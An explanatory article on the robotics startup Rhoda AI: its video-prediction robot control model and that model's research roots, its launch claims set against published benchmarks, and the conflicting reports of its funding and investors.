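The method was slow because a large network had to process every sampled point. A picture 256 pixels square with 48 points per ray needs more than three million evaluations. EG3D (2022), on which Chan was again a lead author, replaced most of this computation with lookups in three flat grids of features set at right angles to each other. The program looks up a point's position on each grid, adds the three results and passes the sum through a very small network. Three grids of 256 by 256 have about 197,000 cells,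 while a solid block of the same resolution has 16.8 million, or 85 times as many. Fast image-generating networks could also produce the flat grids directly, so EG3D was much faster and produced much more detail.

Two papers from 2023 came closer to video. GeNVS starts from as little as one picture and generates views of the same scene from other positions. DiffDreamer learns from landscape photographs collected online and generates a long flight into a scene. Both have to keep each new view consistent with earlier ones. A robot's video model must do this too, which is harder because objects move.

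Chan then spent about half a year at World Labs, which builds models that generate 3D worlds. The launch release lists his role there as generative model architect.

Wooten presents the move to robots as a repeat of the same insight, with internet video in place of photographs. The parallel is good but incomplete, because pi-GAN has a known formula connecting the 3D scene to the photograph, which the network can work backwards through, while no such formula connects a video of a person opening a box to the joint movements of a particular robot arm. Rhoda has to learn that connection from recordings of the robot, so its method still needs some teleoperation data.

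### Making video models usable for control

During the stealth period, the founders had to turn this idea into a model that could control a robot. Wooten says that most video models take around 30 seconds to generate a clip, and that Rhoda's runs twice as fast as real time. A model that only matched real time would finish each prediction just as it went out of date. At twice that speed, the model could predict half a second of video in a quarter of a second. If sending the result to the robot and processing it took another tenth of a second, only 0.15 seconds of the prediction would still be in the future.

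Rhoda's base model learned from hundreds of years of video, according to Cho, Paxton and Duan, hosts of the podcast RoboPapers, who interviewed Chan and his colleagues Changan Chen and Tongzhou Mu. Rhoda AI says there were hundreds of millions of videos. The two figures agree if the average clip lasts about half a minute, since a million clips of that length add up to about a year.

The largest robot dataset Wooten mentions, 700,000 hours, comes to about 80 years, so Rhoda's "hundreds of years" of video may be only several times longer. Its advantage probably lies more in variety and cost, since the clips show a very wide range of objects, places and people, and nobody had to operate a robot to make them.

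Rhoda has not published its model in enough detail for outsiders to tell which techniques it uses, but Wetzstein's laboratory published work on the same obstacles throughout the stealth period. Most of its video papers use diffusion models. During training, engineers add random noise to real images or video, and a network learns to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Each step requires a pass through the whole network, which is the main reason video generation is slow. The laboratory's pi-Flow (2026) trains a second network to imitate the first in far fewer passes. It deals with still images, but a robot developer needs a similar reduction.

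Memory is another obstacle. A robot emptying a box may need to remember what it has already taken out, but consulting every past frame takes more and more computation as the history grows. *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention* (2025), by Lvmin Zhang, Wetzstein and others, describes how to give older frames less space. If the newest frame takes up 1,000 units, the one before it 500, the next 250 and so on, the total never reaches 2,000, however long the history is. The oldest frames become very coarse, so this works best when recent events matter most. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025), also from Wetzstein's group with outside co-authors, describes a model that instead carries a running summary of the past from frame to frame.

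Errors also build up. Rhoda says it uses an autoregressive model, which generates each piece of video from the pieces before it. During training those earlier pieces are real video, but in use the model has generated them itself, so each new piece repeats their small flaws and adds more. After a while objects appear to melt or colours shift, which researchers call drift.

Drift is a smaller problem for a robot than for a film generator, as long as the robot keeps receiving camera images. Rhoda's system takes in new images every few hundred milliseconds and uses them to replace its predictions before the errors can grow far. But Wooten also wants the model to plan, for instance by simulating several ways to solve a puzzle and choosing one that works. A 30-second plan made of half-second predictions is a chain of 60, with no camera images to correct the errors.

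Chan and Wetzstein co-wrote BAgger (2026), a paper on drift, with Ryan Po and a co-author listed as C. Chen, very probably Changan Chen. Their method has the model generate video from its own output until the quality falls, then builds training examples that lead from the damaged frames back to good ones, so that the model learns to recover. The paper is the closest public link between Rhoda's research team and the model it was building, although it concerns video generation in general, not robots.

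A C. Chen is also first author of *The Language of Motion* (2025), written with Wetzstein, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and others. It describes a single model that handles speech, text and human movement. If this is again Rhoda's Changan Chen, he brought experience modeling human movement, which is what a robot model has to learn from in most useful internet video.

CoT-VLA (2025), which Wetzstein wrote with Qingqing Zhao, the Stanford roboticist Chelsea Finn and others, would have been the most revealing paper for a competitor. Before it acts, the CoT-VLA model generates an image of what the scene should look like a little later, then chooses a short series of movements to get there. Rhoda's model goes further by predicting continuous video and starting from a video model instead of a vision-language model. But the basic method of generating an image first and then choosing movements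 was published about a year before Rhoda announced its version. Secrecy therefore protected Rhoda's engineering, training data and customers' names more than the underlying idea, much of which was already public.

### Vincent Sitzmann and Diffusion Forcing

In June 2026, three months after the launch, Vincent Sitzmann became an adviser to Rhoda. He is an assistant professor at MIT who also trained in Wetzstein's laboratory, as a doctoral student from 2017 to 2020. Chan's pi-GAN used a type of network built from sine waves that Sitzmann, Wetzstein and others had introduced in 2020. The "pi" refers to this type of network and stands for "periodic implicit".

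Sitzmann's group at MIT is known for Diffusion Forcing, a training method published in the summer of 2024, shortly before Rhoda began. Its lead author was Boyuan Chen, then a doctoral student. MIT CSAIL's page *Boyuan Chen* lists it among his influential papers, along with a follow-up called History Guidance.

Diffusion Forcing combines two ways of generating a sequence. Let each frame *t* have its own noise level *k*, from 0 for a clean frame to *K* for pure noise. The approaches differ in the levels that the model meets during training:

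| Method | Noise levels in training | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | Past frames at 0, next frame anywhere from 0 to *K* | Can continue for any length | Small errors build up |
| Full-sequence diffusion | The same *k* for every frame | Consistent over the whole clip | Fixed length, and no natural way to add new observations |
| Diffusion Forcing | A separate random *k* for each frame | Can do either, or mix them | The network has to learn many more combinations |

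After training on every mixture, the model can treat frames differently according to how certain they are. Past camera images are clean, the next moment can be nearly clean, and events several seconds away stay blurred until more information arrives. This suits a robot, which has to commit to its next movement but gains little from settling the details of one ten seconds away.

The method can also reduce drift. When the model continues from its own generated frames, engineers can label those frames as slightly noisy even though they look clean. The model has learned not to rely on every detail of a noisy frame, so it passes on fewer of its own mistakes. BAgger also addresses drift, by training the model to recover from its mistakes.

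Sitzmann's group has since moved closer to Rhoda's subject. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presented a system in May, a month before he became an adviser. Its planner takes real camera frames and a written instruction and generates a video of what should happen next. Different instructions produce different videos from the same starting frames. The group also released a notebook that lets others try the planner without a robot.

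Sitzmann joined too late to have shaped the model that Rhoda launched, at least as an adviser, but his arrival shows that the company was still drawing on the same academic circle after it left stealth. He, Chan and Wetzstein have all worked from the premise that a network can learn how the physical world behaves from ordinary images. They know that approach as well as anyone, but a team with so much shared background may also be slow to notice where it fails.

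### A humanoid maker or a model company?

Rhoda settled early on factories and warehouses as its market. Wooten says the founders also considered homes, hospitals and hotels, and chose industry mainly for economic reasons. People expect a home robot to cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Staffing one factory workstation around the clock can cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year, so an industrial customer can pay far more. Factories also have maintenance staff on site, and the tasks there vary within limits that a robot can learn fairly quickly.

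The first public coverage of Rhoda emphasized humanoid robots. On October 15, 2025, Forbes published "These Well-Funded AI Startups Are Building Humanoid Robots In Stealth". The article's summary, which Simplify reproduces, described Rhoda and Genesis AI as developing humanoids to compete with those of Figure AI and Tesla. Five months later, Rhoda presented itself as the developer of a robot foundation model that other manufacturers would eventually be able to license.

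The change seems to be mostly in presentation rather than direction. The trademark application of April 2025 already covered both industrial robots and an AI model that gives them commands. On launch day, Singh told reporters that Rhoda planned humanoid-style robots and its own hardware, according to SiliconANGLE. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026), he called Rhoda a full-stack robotics company, meaning one that makes both the machine and its software. An undated job advertisement, Rhoda AI's *Research Engineer*, described work on humanoid hardware and on "video world models" in the same sentence.

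According to Wooten, the founders started with the model, before the hardware, because they saw it as the bottleneck. He points out that a bird can weave a nest with only a beak. Rhoda later surveyed more than 120 existing hardware options, found that none met its needs, and began designing a robot with a humanoid upper body on wheels. Wooten does not date the survey. If Forbes was right that Rhoda was developing a humanoid by October 2025, the company must have decided to design its own robot at least five months before the launch.

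Rhoda had good reasons to lead with the model in March. It had test results for its software on robot arms it had bought, but no finished robot of its own to show. Several better-known companies were already pitching humanoids, while few could say that their robots learned mainly from internet video. The Forbes description was accurate but narrower than Rhoda's plans.

### How much money Rhoda raised before the launch

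Rhoda already had a lot of money before it announced the $450 million. The main unresolved questions about the stealth period are how much it had and whether the $450 million includes that money. The published figures differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Uncanny Squad's *DEEP DIVE #1*, a newsletter item on the Forbes report, put the amount raised at about $100 million each for Rhoda and Genesis AI. The blurb on the job board Clera listed over $225 million for Rhoda, and Rhoda's own advertisement for a research engineer listed "over $400M raised". For the total after the launch, the company database Simplify lists $680 million over three rounds, while Kscope, another database, lists $450 million in one.

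| Source | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Uncanny Squad, on the Forbes report | October 2025 | About $100 million |
| Clera job board | Undated | Over $225 million |
| Rhoda AI job advertisement | Undated | Over $400 million |
| Rhoda AI launch release | March 10, 2026 | $450 million Series A |
| Simplify | Late 2026 | $680 million, three rounds |
| Kscope | After the launch | $450 million, one round |

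The Clera figure of "over $225 million" almost certainly dates from the stealth period, because a company trying to attract recruits would not advertise $225 million after announcing $450 million. It also fits Simplify's total of $680 million, which leaves $230 million after subtracting the Series A. Rhoda therefore probably raised between $225 million and $230 million before the Series A.

The newsletter's $100 million is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It is close to Genesis AI's $105 million seed round and may be a rough figure for both companies. Forbes's summary mentioned "hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding" for the two, which fits a combined total of about $330 million better than $200 million. The newsletter may also have described only one of two early Rhoda rounds, since Simplify's count implies two before the Series A.

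Rhoda may have raised about $230 million in earlier rounds and then sold $450 million of new shares, for a total of about $680 million. Or the $450 million may include the early money, in which case only about $220 million was new. A company can collect a single round in several payments over many months, known as closings. It can also take cash early in exchange for a promise of shares, which it issues once it sets a price for the round. Either practice would let Rhoda truthfully announce a $450 million Series A that included money it had already spent.

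Simplify's total is weaker evidence for separate rounds than it seems, because a database that recorded $230 million in 2025 and $450 million in 2026 would add the two figures even if the second included the first. The match with Clera is evidence that Rhoda raised the early money, but not that this money was separate from the $450 million. Kscope is not reliable evidence against separate rounds either. It puts Rhoda's workforce at about 1,000, while Simplify puts it at 51 to 200, and Kscope may have missed the earlier rounds.

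The job advertisement is the best evidence that the $450 million includes earlier money. Companies usually quote recruits the largest figure they can, and one that had raised $680 million would have no reason to say only "over $400M". But the advertisement may have appeared during the last round, when the total had passed $400 million but not yet reached $680 million, or its writer may have meant only the Series A.

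Rhoda's official statements don't settle whether it raised $450 million in a single round or $680 million across separate rounds. The launch release gives $450 million "in Series A funding" and mentions no earlier round. Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that advised Rhoda on the deal, also describes it as a single Series A in a note on its website. Form D filings could help, if Rhoda made any. Separate filings for separate offerings would point to $680 million, while a single filing amended upwards would suggest that one round had grown.

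The difference matters when judging the price. At a post-money valuation of $1.7 billion, $450 million of new cash would buy 26.5% of the company. If only $220 million was new, it would buy about 13%, and the investors who set the final price would have risked about half as much on it. With $450 million of new money in March 2026, Rhoda could afford to develop a model and a robot at the same time for years, but if it had already spent part of that sum, it would need to raise more money much sooner.

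## The March 2026 launch and what the company showed

Rhoda introduced FutureVision in a press release on March 10, 2026. It also released a launch video of robot arms at work, and Singh gave interviews. A technical post from the same month described the underlying DVA model. Only the software was new, as Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda was using seven-jointed industrial arms, bought from another company, that would otherwise run conventional factory programs.

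### How the DVA model works

Rhoda trains the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network receives the beginning of a video clip and predicts the frames that follow. The training program compares the prediction with the real frames and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the clips, because the real frames serve as the correct answers. According to TBPN Digest, some of Rhoda's hundreds of millions of clips, such as those of waves on a beach, had no obvious connection to robots. Singh argued that the model could learn some physics from all of them, and compared this to ChatGPT, whose developers didn't train it only on Shakespeare.

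The collection is large but not unique. NVIDIA used 348 million videos of real-world motion and 767 million images to train Cosmos 3, an open model that other developers can build on.

Rhoda calls its autoregressive network causal because no predicted frame depends on later ones. In January 2026, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented LingBot-VA, a model from other developers that also generates video piece by piece but learns to predict frames and choose movements together. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), who developed LingBot-VA's successor, argue that video models designed for making digital content are inherently inadequate for physical work, which supports Rhoda's decision to train its own model.

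In the second stage, the system learns from teleoperation data how a particular robot behaves and how to turn a predicted video into movements. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, works out which movements would produce the result shown in the video. It is called "inverse" because ordinary dynamics works out the result of a given movement.

Suppose that turning one joint by 1 degree moves the gripper 4 pixels across the camera image. If the predicted video shows the gripper 12 pixels further on, the joint should turn 3 degrees. A real arm has several joints that each move many pixels, so the computer has to find the combination that fits best. Li and colleagues at MIT, whose system VERA has the same two-part design, write the relation as:

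- pixel movement = J × joint movement

Here J is a grid of numbers that a network estimates from the current image. VERA compares successive predicted frames to measure the pixel movement, then solves the equation for the joint movement. Rhoda's translator may work differently, but it also has to turn predicted frames into joint movement.

### Breaking down a box

The photograph that The Robot Report ran with its launch story shows two robot arms opening a box. Wooten's own example of a fairly complex task is unpacking a product and recycling the packaging. The cycle for such a job would go roughly like this, with invented details:

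1. **Observe.** The cameras show a carton with one flap still closed. The video model receives this image, several hundred earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints and possibly a written instruction.
2. **Predict.** The model generates about half a second of video in which the left gripper steadies the carton and the right one starts to lift the flap.
3. **Convert.** The inverse dynamics model turns those frames into a short series of movements for both arms.
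4. **Act.** The arms carry out the movements, but the flap is stuck to a strip of tape and rises only half as far as predicted.
5. **Observe again.** New images show the half-raised flap. The next prediction starts from there, and might show the gripper sliding along to get a better hold.

A robot that planned the whole job in advance and never looked again would carry on as though the flap were open. A VLA can also use closed-loop control, taking a new image after every few movements. The DVA model differs in that it chooses what to do next in the video, and the rest of the system only has to carry out that choice.

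The earlier frames serve as the robot's memory, for instance of tape it has already cut on the carton's underside. Rhoda AI says most VLAs receive only a few frames, while the DVA model receives hundreds. At ten frames a second, 300 frames would cover half a minute, which is shorter than many factory jobs.

Rhoda also uses this memory for what it calls one-shot learning. A person performs a task once in front of the camera, and the robot imitates it without further training. Wooten said Rhoda had shown a couple of such demonstrations but was still doing a lot of research on the technique. He guessed that robots able to start a new job from a spoken or visual instruction alone were one to two years away.

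### Several times a second, or dozens?

The release says the cycle repeats every few hundred milliseconds, or roughly three to five times a second. Sriram reported for Reuters that it repeats dozens of times a second. The release's figure is almost certainly right for the full cycle of observing, predicting and acting, because the technical post says "multiple times per second" and Wooten says a couple of times a second or more.

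Reuters may have reported the rate of a different process. Wooten describes a separate low-level control layer that runs on the robot, while the video prediction can run either there or in the cloud. One prediction can supply many small movement commands. If a new prediction arrives every 300 milliseconds and contains ten commands, the arm receives about 33 commands a second, which would fit Reuters's "dozens". Reuters doesn't explain its number, so this is a guess.

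Other video-based robots also have separate speeds for predicting and moving. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that takes about 170 milliseconds on one graphics card to compute a batch of movements. It could therefore make at most about six predictions a second, however quickly the robot carries out the movements in each batch.

The difference affects how well a robot copes with surprises. A part sliding at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, but less than 2 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. The delay matters much less for a carton standing on a table. Video prediction can help if the slide is steady, because the model can generate the part's next position. If the part suddenly slips, the robot has to wait for the next cycle unless its low-level controller reacts first.

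### Ten hours of robot data

The release says that new tasks often require "as little as ten hours" of teleoperation data. The technical post gives about ten hours as the total robot data for complex tasks with many steps, in line with Wooten's eight to ten. The summary of the RoboPapers interview with Rhoda AI researchers says as little as 20 hours. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since tasks differ, but they all describe the favourable end of a range, not an average.

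If each demonstration takes two minutes, ten hours comes to 300 demonstrations, which a couple of operators could record within a week, including time to reset the scene. The cost would hardly matter to a factory that will run the job for years.

The robot's reliability after those ten hours matters more. A system might succeed 80% of the time after ten hours but need another hundred hours to reach 99%. In its technical post, the company says the robots perform such tasks "reliably", but the release gives no success rate after ten hours. It also doesn't compare a DVA model with a VLA trained on the same recordings, which would be the fairest test of how much the internet video contributes.

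Research results make the claim more believable. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that NVIDIA's video-based model DreamZero adapts to a new robot with only 30 minutes of "play" data, recordings of the robot moving around without a set task. But its developers had already trained it on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings. If Rhoda's ten hours are the total, its claim is stronger than DreamZero's in that respect and needs stronger evidence.

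### The factory evaluation

The main commercial result in the release comes from what Rhoda AI calls a recent high-volume manufacturing evaluation. Its system completed a "component-processing workflow" in under two minutes per cycle, without human intervention, and beat the customer's targets. Rhoda AI did not name the customer or the component in the release, or give the number of cycles, the length of the test, the failure rate, the targets or the time a human worker takes.

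The number of cycles matters most. At two minutes per cycle, a robot completes 30 cycles in an hour. A robot that fails one time in ten would still complete 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so an hour without a failure only rules out failure rates much above 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cycles without a failure, or ten hours. Even a 1% rate could be a nuisance in a plant that runs day and night, because a robot running 720 cycles a day would stop about seven times.

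"Without human intervention" could mean either that nobody touched the robot during the whole evaluation or that Rhoda timed only the cycles that finished unaided. The economics also depend on how long a worker takes to do the same task. If a worker needs one minute, the customer must buy two robots to replace one person at that station.

SiliconANGLE reported that Rhoda had also run successful tests with an automotive firm "using off-the-shelf parts". The parts were probably the robot's, because Wooten says Rhoda's trials so far used hardware it had bought, but the phrase could also refer to the objects the robot handled. The automotive test and the manufacturing evaluation may be the same event, since a car company would fit the description of a high-volume manufacturer, but neither account gives a name or date that would settle it.

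According to the release, the technology had "demonstrated autonomous operation in production environments". Wooten calls the work up to that point proofs of concept and says shipments for production were still to come. These accounts suggest that Rhoda's robots had worked in trials at real factories, but not that any factory depended on them.

Li and colleagues at MIT cite Rhoda's system as encouraging evidence that the two-part design can scale to real deployments. Their source is Rhoda's own technical post, and their paper reports no separate test of Rhoda's robots, so the citation is not outside confirmation. The paper also comes from the laboratory of Vincent Sitzmann, who later became a Rhoda adviser.

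### Why Singh thinks collected data is too narrow

Singh argues that rival methods rely on deliberately collected data, which leaves out too much. The people recording it decide which objects to use, where to put them and how to light them, so the recordings contain mainly the variations they thought of. According to SiliconANGLE, he told Bloomberg that changing a phone's orientation may be enough to make a model trained by teleoperation fail. Rhoda's model was trained on so many objects at so many angles that it can handle such changes. Singh likewise objects that a simulated warehouse, however detailed its physics, contains only the problems its programmers put there.

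This is a good argument about rare events. No one would think to record a carton closed with a shoelace to train a robot, but internet video probably includes a few. The argument is weaker for the factory work itself, because internet video shows many human hands but relatively few industrial grippers, and it may not show the factory's own components at all.

VLA developers can also respond by collecting more varied data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the paper on DreamZero, acknowledges that VLAs have learned to work in new environments after people recorded specific tasks in hundreds of different places. But it argues that this approach hasn't given them completely new skills.

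Researchers usually call the video-based alternatives world-action models (WAMs). Rhoda's DVA is a "cascade" WAM, which generates video first and then passes it to an inverse dynamics model. According to the 2026 tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models*, one advantage is that developers can train the two parts on different data. The first part can learn from video that has no record of robot movements.

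### What happened when researchers compared them

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that, on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as the best VLAs. Li and colleagues then tested their own VERA against DreamZero and π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, using versions of all three trained on the same public dataset of robot recordings. On simple instructions such as picking up a named object, DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and π0.5 30%. π0.5 often ignored the instruction and went for the wrong object.

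VERA did better than both on harder instructions, such as pressing the button that matches a wrench's colour. It also found a button behind a wall, visible from only one of three cameras. The team thinks this is because keeping the video model separate preserves abilities that fade when developers also train it to produce movements. This is the best published support for Rhoda's type of design, although it comes from the developers of one of the competing systems.

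VERA's failures on the simple tasks are just as relevant to Rhoda. In those attempts, the generated video showed the robot finishing the job, but the translator that turns video into movement was not accurate enough. In a simulated test with a robot arm, VERA succeeded 94% of the time with its own translator and never with a more basic one, using the same video model. Internet video can do little about this, because the translator has to learn from a robot.

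The result also weakens Rhoda's claim that engineers can inspect the robot's decisions and verify that its behaviour is safe by watching the generated video. They can catch a bad plan this way, but even if the video shows the arm stopping safely short of a worker's hand, the real arm may not stop there.

Contact is another weak point, because a finger resting on a strip of tape looks almost the same as a finger pressing hard on it. VERA cannot infer force from camera images, and its translation gets worse when little in the picture moves. *Veo-Act* (2026) likewise describes video generation as inaccurate in tasks with a lot of contact, where VLAs often give more precise control. A VLA that relies on cameras doesn't measure force either, but it learns directly from the movements a person chose at the moment of contact. Rhoda's model also receives the positions of the robot's joints, which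 helps somewhat, since a joint that stops short of its target has probably met resistance.

### Coping with changed conditions

Singh's main promise is that Rhoda's robots will cope with conditions they weren't prepared for. Researchers have tested this for video-based models in general, with conflicting results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared success rates in benchmarks that disturb the robot's surroundings and concluded that video-based models generalize better than VLAs (*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*). In September, Wang and colleagues found that VLAs did better under unfamiliar conditions, though their video-based models did better under familiar ones.

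The table gives some of the scores that Wang and colleagues collected for LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes seven things about a scene, including the camera position, lighting and layout. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Type | Camera changes | Image noise | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 87.2 | 97.7 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
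| ABot-M0.5 | Video-based | 70.5 | 75.5 | 83.4 |
| ImageWAM | Video-based | 80.8 | 93.8 | 83.1 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Video-based | 75.8 | 92.7 | 82.2 |
| OpenWAM-α | Video-based | 33.8 | 39.8 | 69.2 |
| π0 | VLA | 13.8 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| Fast-WAM | Video-based | 16.4 | 37.7 | 51.5 |

The best VLA leads the best video-based model by less than six points, while the gap between the best and worst model of either type is more than 30 points. The choice between VLA and video evidently matters less than how well a team carries it out. This probably also explains why the two papers disagree, since the answer depends on which models of each type they compare.

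Wang and colleagues say their model, OpenWAM-α, performs poorly partly because errors accumulate over a long predicted video. ImageWAM predicts only one future frame and does much better. Rhoda's half-second predictions should limit this problem, though they are still longer than a single frame.

OpenWAM-α started from a general video generator and was then trained on about 3,500 hours of real robot recordings, 1,440 hours of simulation and 1,440 hours of first-person human video. It still did badly when the camera moved. Wang and colleagues also blame this on too little variety in its recordings of single-armed robots, and conclude that large, diverse collections of robot data remain decisive for both types of model. This second explanation is more awkward for Rhoda, which is betting that enough internet video can replace most of that data. Rhoda's base model may suit the job better than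 the one OpenWAM-α started from, but the result is a reason to want evidence from outside the company.

### Does the robot need to generate video at all?

Some researchers accept that video is good training material but doubt that a robot should generate it while working. Fast-WAM learns to predict video and movements together, then skips the video when it controls a robot. *MV-WAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM's developers found most of the benefit came from what the network learned in training. If that holds for larger models, Rhoda spent much of its stealth period making video generation fast enough to use on a robot when it could have skipped that step.

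Leaving out the video prediction would save computing time. *W2A* (2026) describes a method that uses a video model only as a teacher and discards it before the robot starts work. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) keeps the predicted future so that people can still inspect it, but replaces the usual repeated steps with a single one. VLAs can also be slow to run, according to Physical Intelligence, which develops them. The company says a late response could spill hot coffee in somebody's lap.

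Fast-WAM's average, the lowest in the table, is weak evidence that skipping the video makes a robot less adaptable, because Fast-WAM also had no pretraining on robot data. OpenWAM-α performed poorly when the camera changed even though it generates video while running. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) offers slightly better support for Rhoda. In simulation, video-based models often made more progress towards the right object and disturbed nearby objects less than VLAs did. The paper cautions that its evidence doesn't establish that predicting the future caused the difference.

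Results from factory use may settle the argument before research does. Wooten says that virtually no robots that learn from data have moved from the laboratory into real use, and the numbers are small. Robot.com, which sells a wheeled humanoid for kitchens and warehouses, had fewer than 40 in commercial use with about a dozen customers in June 2026, according to Particle.news' *Robot.com Launches R-noid Humanoid for Repetitive Workplace Tasks* (2026). Rhoda would provide better evidence than anything it showed in March if it ran a few dozen robots on full shifts for several months and published the number of stoppages.

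## The $450 million Series A: who invested and on what terms

Investors put $450 million into Rhoda AI before it had published any results from robots working full factory shifts. In its press release, Rhoda AI named nine firms and one individual, the venture capitalist John Doerr, among its backers. The firms include Premji Invest (an Indian billionaire's investment office) and Silicon Valley venture firms such as Khosla Ventures and Mayfield. Jagdeep Singh told the podcast host Alejandro Cremades that Bill Gates, who is not named in the release, had also invested.

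### Who led the round

Premji Invest probably led the $450 million Series A. Bloomberg, Axios (2026) and SiliconANGLE all named it as the lead investor on launch day. Ben's Bites, a news site, reproduces the headline of the Bloomberg article, and Simplify carries a summary of the article that also names Premji Invest.

These reports may all go back to Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE quoted from Bloomberg's interview with Singh, so its writer had evidently read that story. Axios named Premji Invest as the leader but also listed it among the firms that joined. Its writer probably copied the alphabetical list of backers from the press release and got the leader from somewhere else. Still, Bloomberg had interviewed Singh, who certainly knew who led the round.

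The release does not name a lead investor, but Premji Invest may have led the round. Companies usually quote the lead investor, and the release quotes only two investors: Sandesh Patnam, managing partner of Premji Invest, and Jens Wiese of Leitmotif. Patnam's quotation is longer, and only his discusses how his firm decides to invest.

Other accounts disagree about who led the round. Wilson Sonsini, Rhoda's law firm, describes it as "led by" all nine firms and Doerr. Although the firm's lawyers knew who had negotiated the deal, ten investors can hardly all have led it. The firm's note lists the names in almost the same order as the release, so the writer probably copied the list and used "led by" loosely.

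TBPN Digest says Khosla Ventures led the round, but it is a machine-made summary of a launch-day interview with Singh, and such a summary can easily mislabel a well-known investor as the lead. Parsers VC's *Rhoda AI Secures $450M to Redefine Industrial Robotics* (2026), an aggregator's article published nine days later, says that Temasek "anchored" the round. An anchor investor commits a large sum early, which encourages others to join, but doesn't necessarily negotiate the price. Temasek could have done that while Premji Invest led, though the launch-day reports don't mention it.

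Different firms may also have led at different times. If the $450 million includes money Rhoda raised in stealth, one investor could have set the terms for the first payments and another for the last. Mayfield may have been an early lead investor, since its managing partner, Navin Chaddha, sits on Rhoda's board. In an interview published by Mayfield, Singh called him "a critical part of both the company-building and the financing effort". But in *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026), Mayfield doesn't claim to have led any round.

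None of these accounts gives the amount that each investor contributed, so Premji Invest's share of the round is unclear.

### Whose money it was

The backers range from ordinary venture firms to a government's investment company.

| Backer | What it is | Main source of its money |
|---|---|---|
| Capricorn Investment Group | Investment firm | Began with the fortune of Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president |
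| John Doerr | Longtime partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins | His own |
| Khosla Ventures | Venture firm | Outside investors and its founder, Vinod Khosla |
| Leitmotif | Venture firm for manufacturing and clean technology | Volkswagen |
| Matter Venture Partners | Venture firm for chips, robots and other hardware | Outside investors |
| Mayfield | Early-stage venture firm | Outside investors |
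| Premji Invest | Investment office of Azim Premji, founder of the Indian technology company Wipro | Premji's fortune |
| Prelude Ventures | Climate-technology venture firm | The family of the investor Nat Simons |
| Temasek | Singapore's state-owned investment company | The Singapore state |
| Xora | Early-stage technology investor | Temasek |

Premji Invest manages about $15 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its stated primary objective is to support the Azim Premji Foundation's philanthropy, according to Founder Lodge's *Premji Invest*. Part of any profit on Rhoda might therefore fund work with poor communities in India.

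A venture firm that raises money from outsiders normally has about ten years to invest it and pay it back. Premji Invest, Temasek and Doerr have no such deadline. This matters for a company run by Singh, since QuantumScape spent its first ten years without revenue. He told Cremades that he had wanted "long-term thinkers" as investors. Patnam says in the release that his firm takes a long-term view. It may not be willing to wait indefinitely, though, because F4 Fund, which profiles investors, says Premji Invest prefers companies with a credible path to the stock market.

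Some of Rhoda's backers have also invested in other startups doing related work, so their returns don't depend on Rhoda alone. FieldAI (2025), which develops software for robots on building sites and other industrial terrain, lists Khosla Ventures and Temasek among its investors. It planned to spend some of its money on manipulation, which is Rhoda's main business. In the same announcement, Vinod Khosla put FieldAI "at the forefront of the general-purpose robotics revolution". Temasek also backed AMI Labs, a startup that trains models mainly on visual data so that they learn how the real world works. AMI announced its $1.03 billion seed round on the day Rhoda left stealth, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

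Wiese and Chaddha, like Patnam, said publicly what attracted them to Rhoda. Wiese said he was impressed that its system could adapt to conditions that normally require a person to step in, and he hoped such technology would help rich countries rebuild their industry.

Chaddha gave the most detailed commercial case. In Mayfield's account, 1,000 working robots would bring Rhoda about $100 million a year and 10,000 would bring $1 billion. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, a third to half of the $200,000 to $300,000 that co-founder Andrew Wooten says it can cost to staff one workstation around the clock. A customer would save money if one robot could do all the work at that station, but much of the saving would disappear if the station also needed a second robot or a part-time minder.

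Some of Mayfield's other statements are less careful. The firm puts the world's spending on manual labour at about $30 trillion a year, while Singh told Chaddha it was a little over $10 trillion. Mayfield also says that the factory evaluation was "production", although Wooten calls Rhoda's work at that stage proofs of concept. The jobs section of *Labor as a Service* (2026), Mayfield's launch-week newsletter, describes Rhoda as a maker of software that automates "complex enterprise workflows", though the main article in the same issue correctly describes its robots.

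### The backers who knew Singh from QuantumScape

At least five of Rhoda's investors, or people who work for them, had previously been involved with QuantumScape, a battery company. Khosla Ventures invested in it in 2010, and Gates also backed it. Doerr, Wiese and Dipender Saluja of Capricorn were all on its board when it went public in November 2020. Wiese was then an executive at Volkswagen, QuantumScape's most important partner. He later co-founded Leitmotif, which started in 2024 with money from Volkswagen.

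Singh's connection with Vinod Khosla is even older. Khosla, then at Kleiner Perkins, backed Lightera in the late 1990s. When Ciena offered to buy the company, the other investors stood to make more than ten times their money and wanted to accept. Singh told Cremades that only Khosla argued against selling, and that he drove over on a Saturday to try to change the managers' minds. They sold anyway, and Singh now thinks Lightera could have become a great independent company. He also worked at Khosla Ventures before starting QuantumScape.

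QuantumScape's board members had access to test results, budgets and the reasons for delays, which outsiders lacked. Three people who had sat on the board, or their firms, later invested with Singh again. This is good evidence that he kept their confidence, and it counts against the more extreme accusations that short sellers made against QuantumScape.

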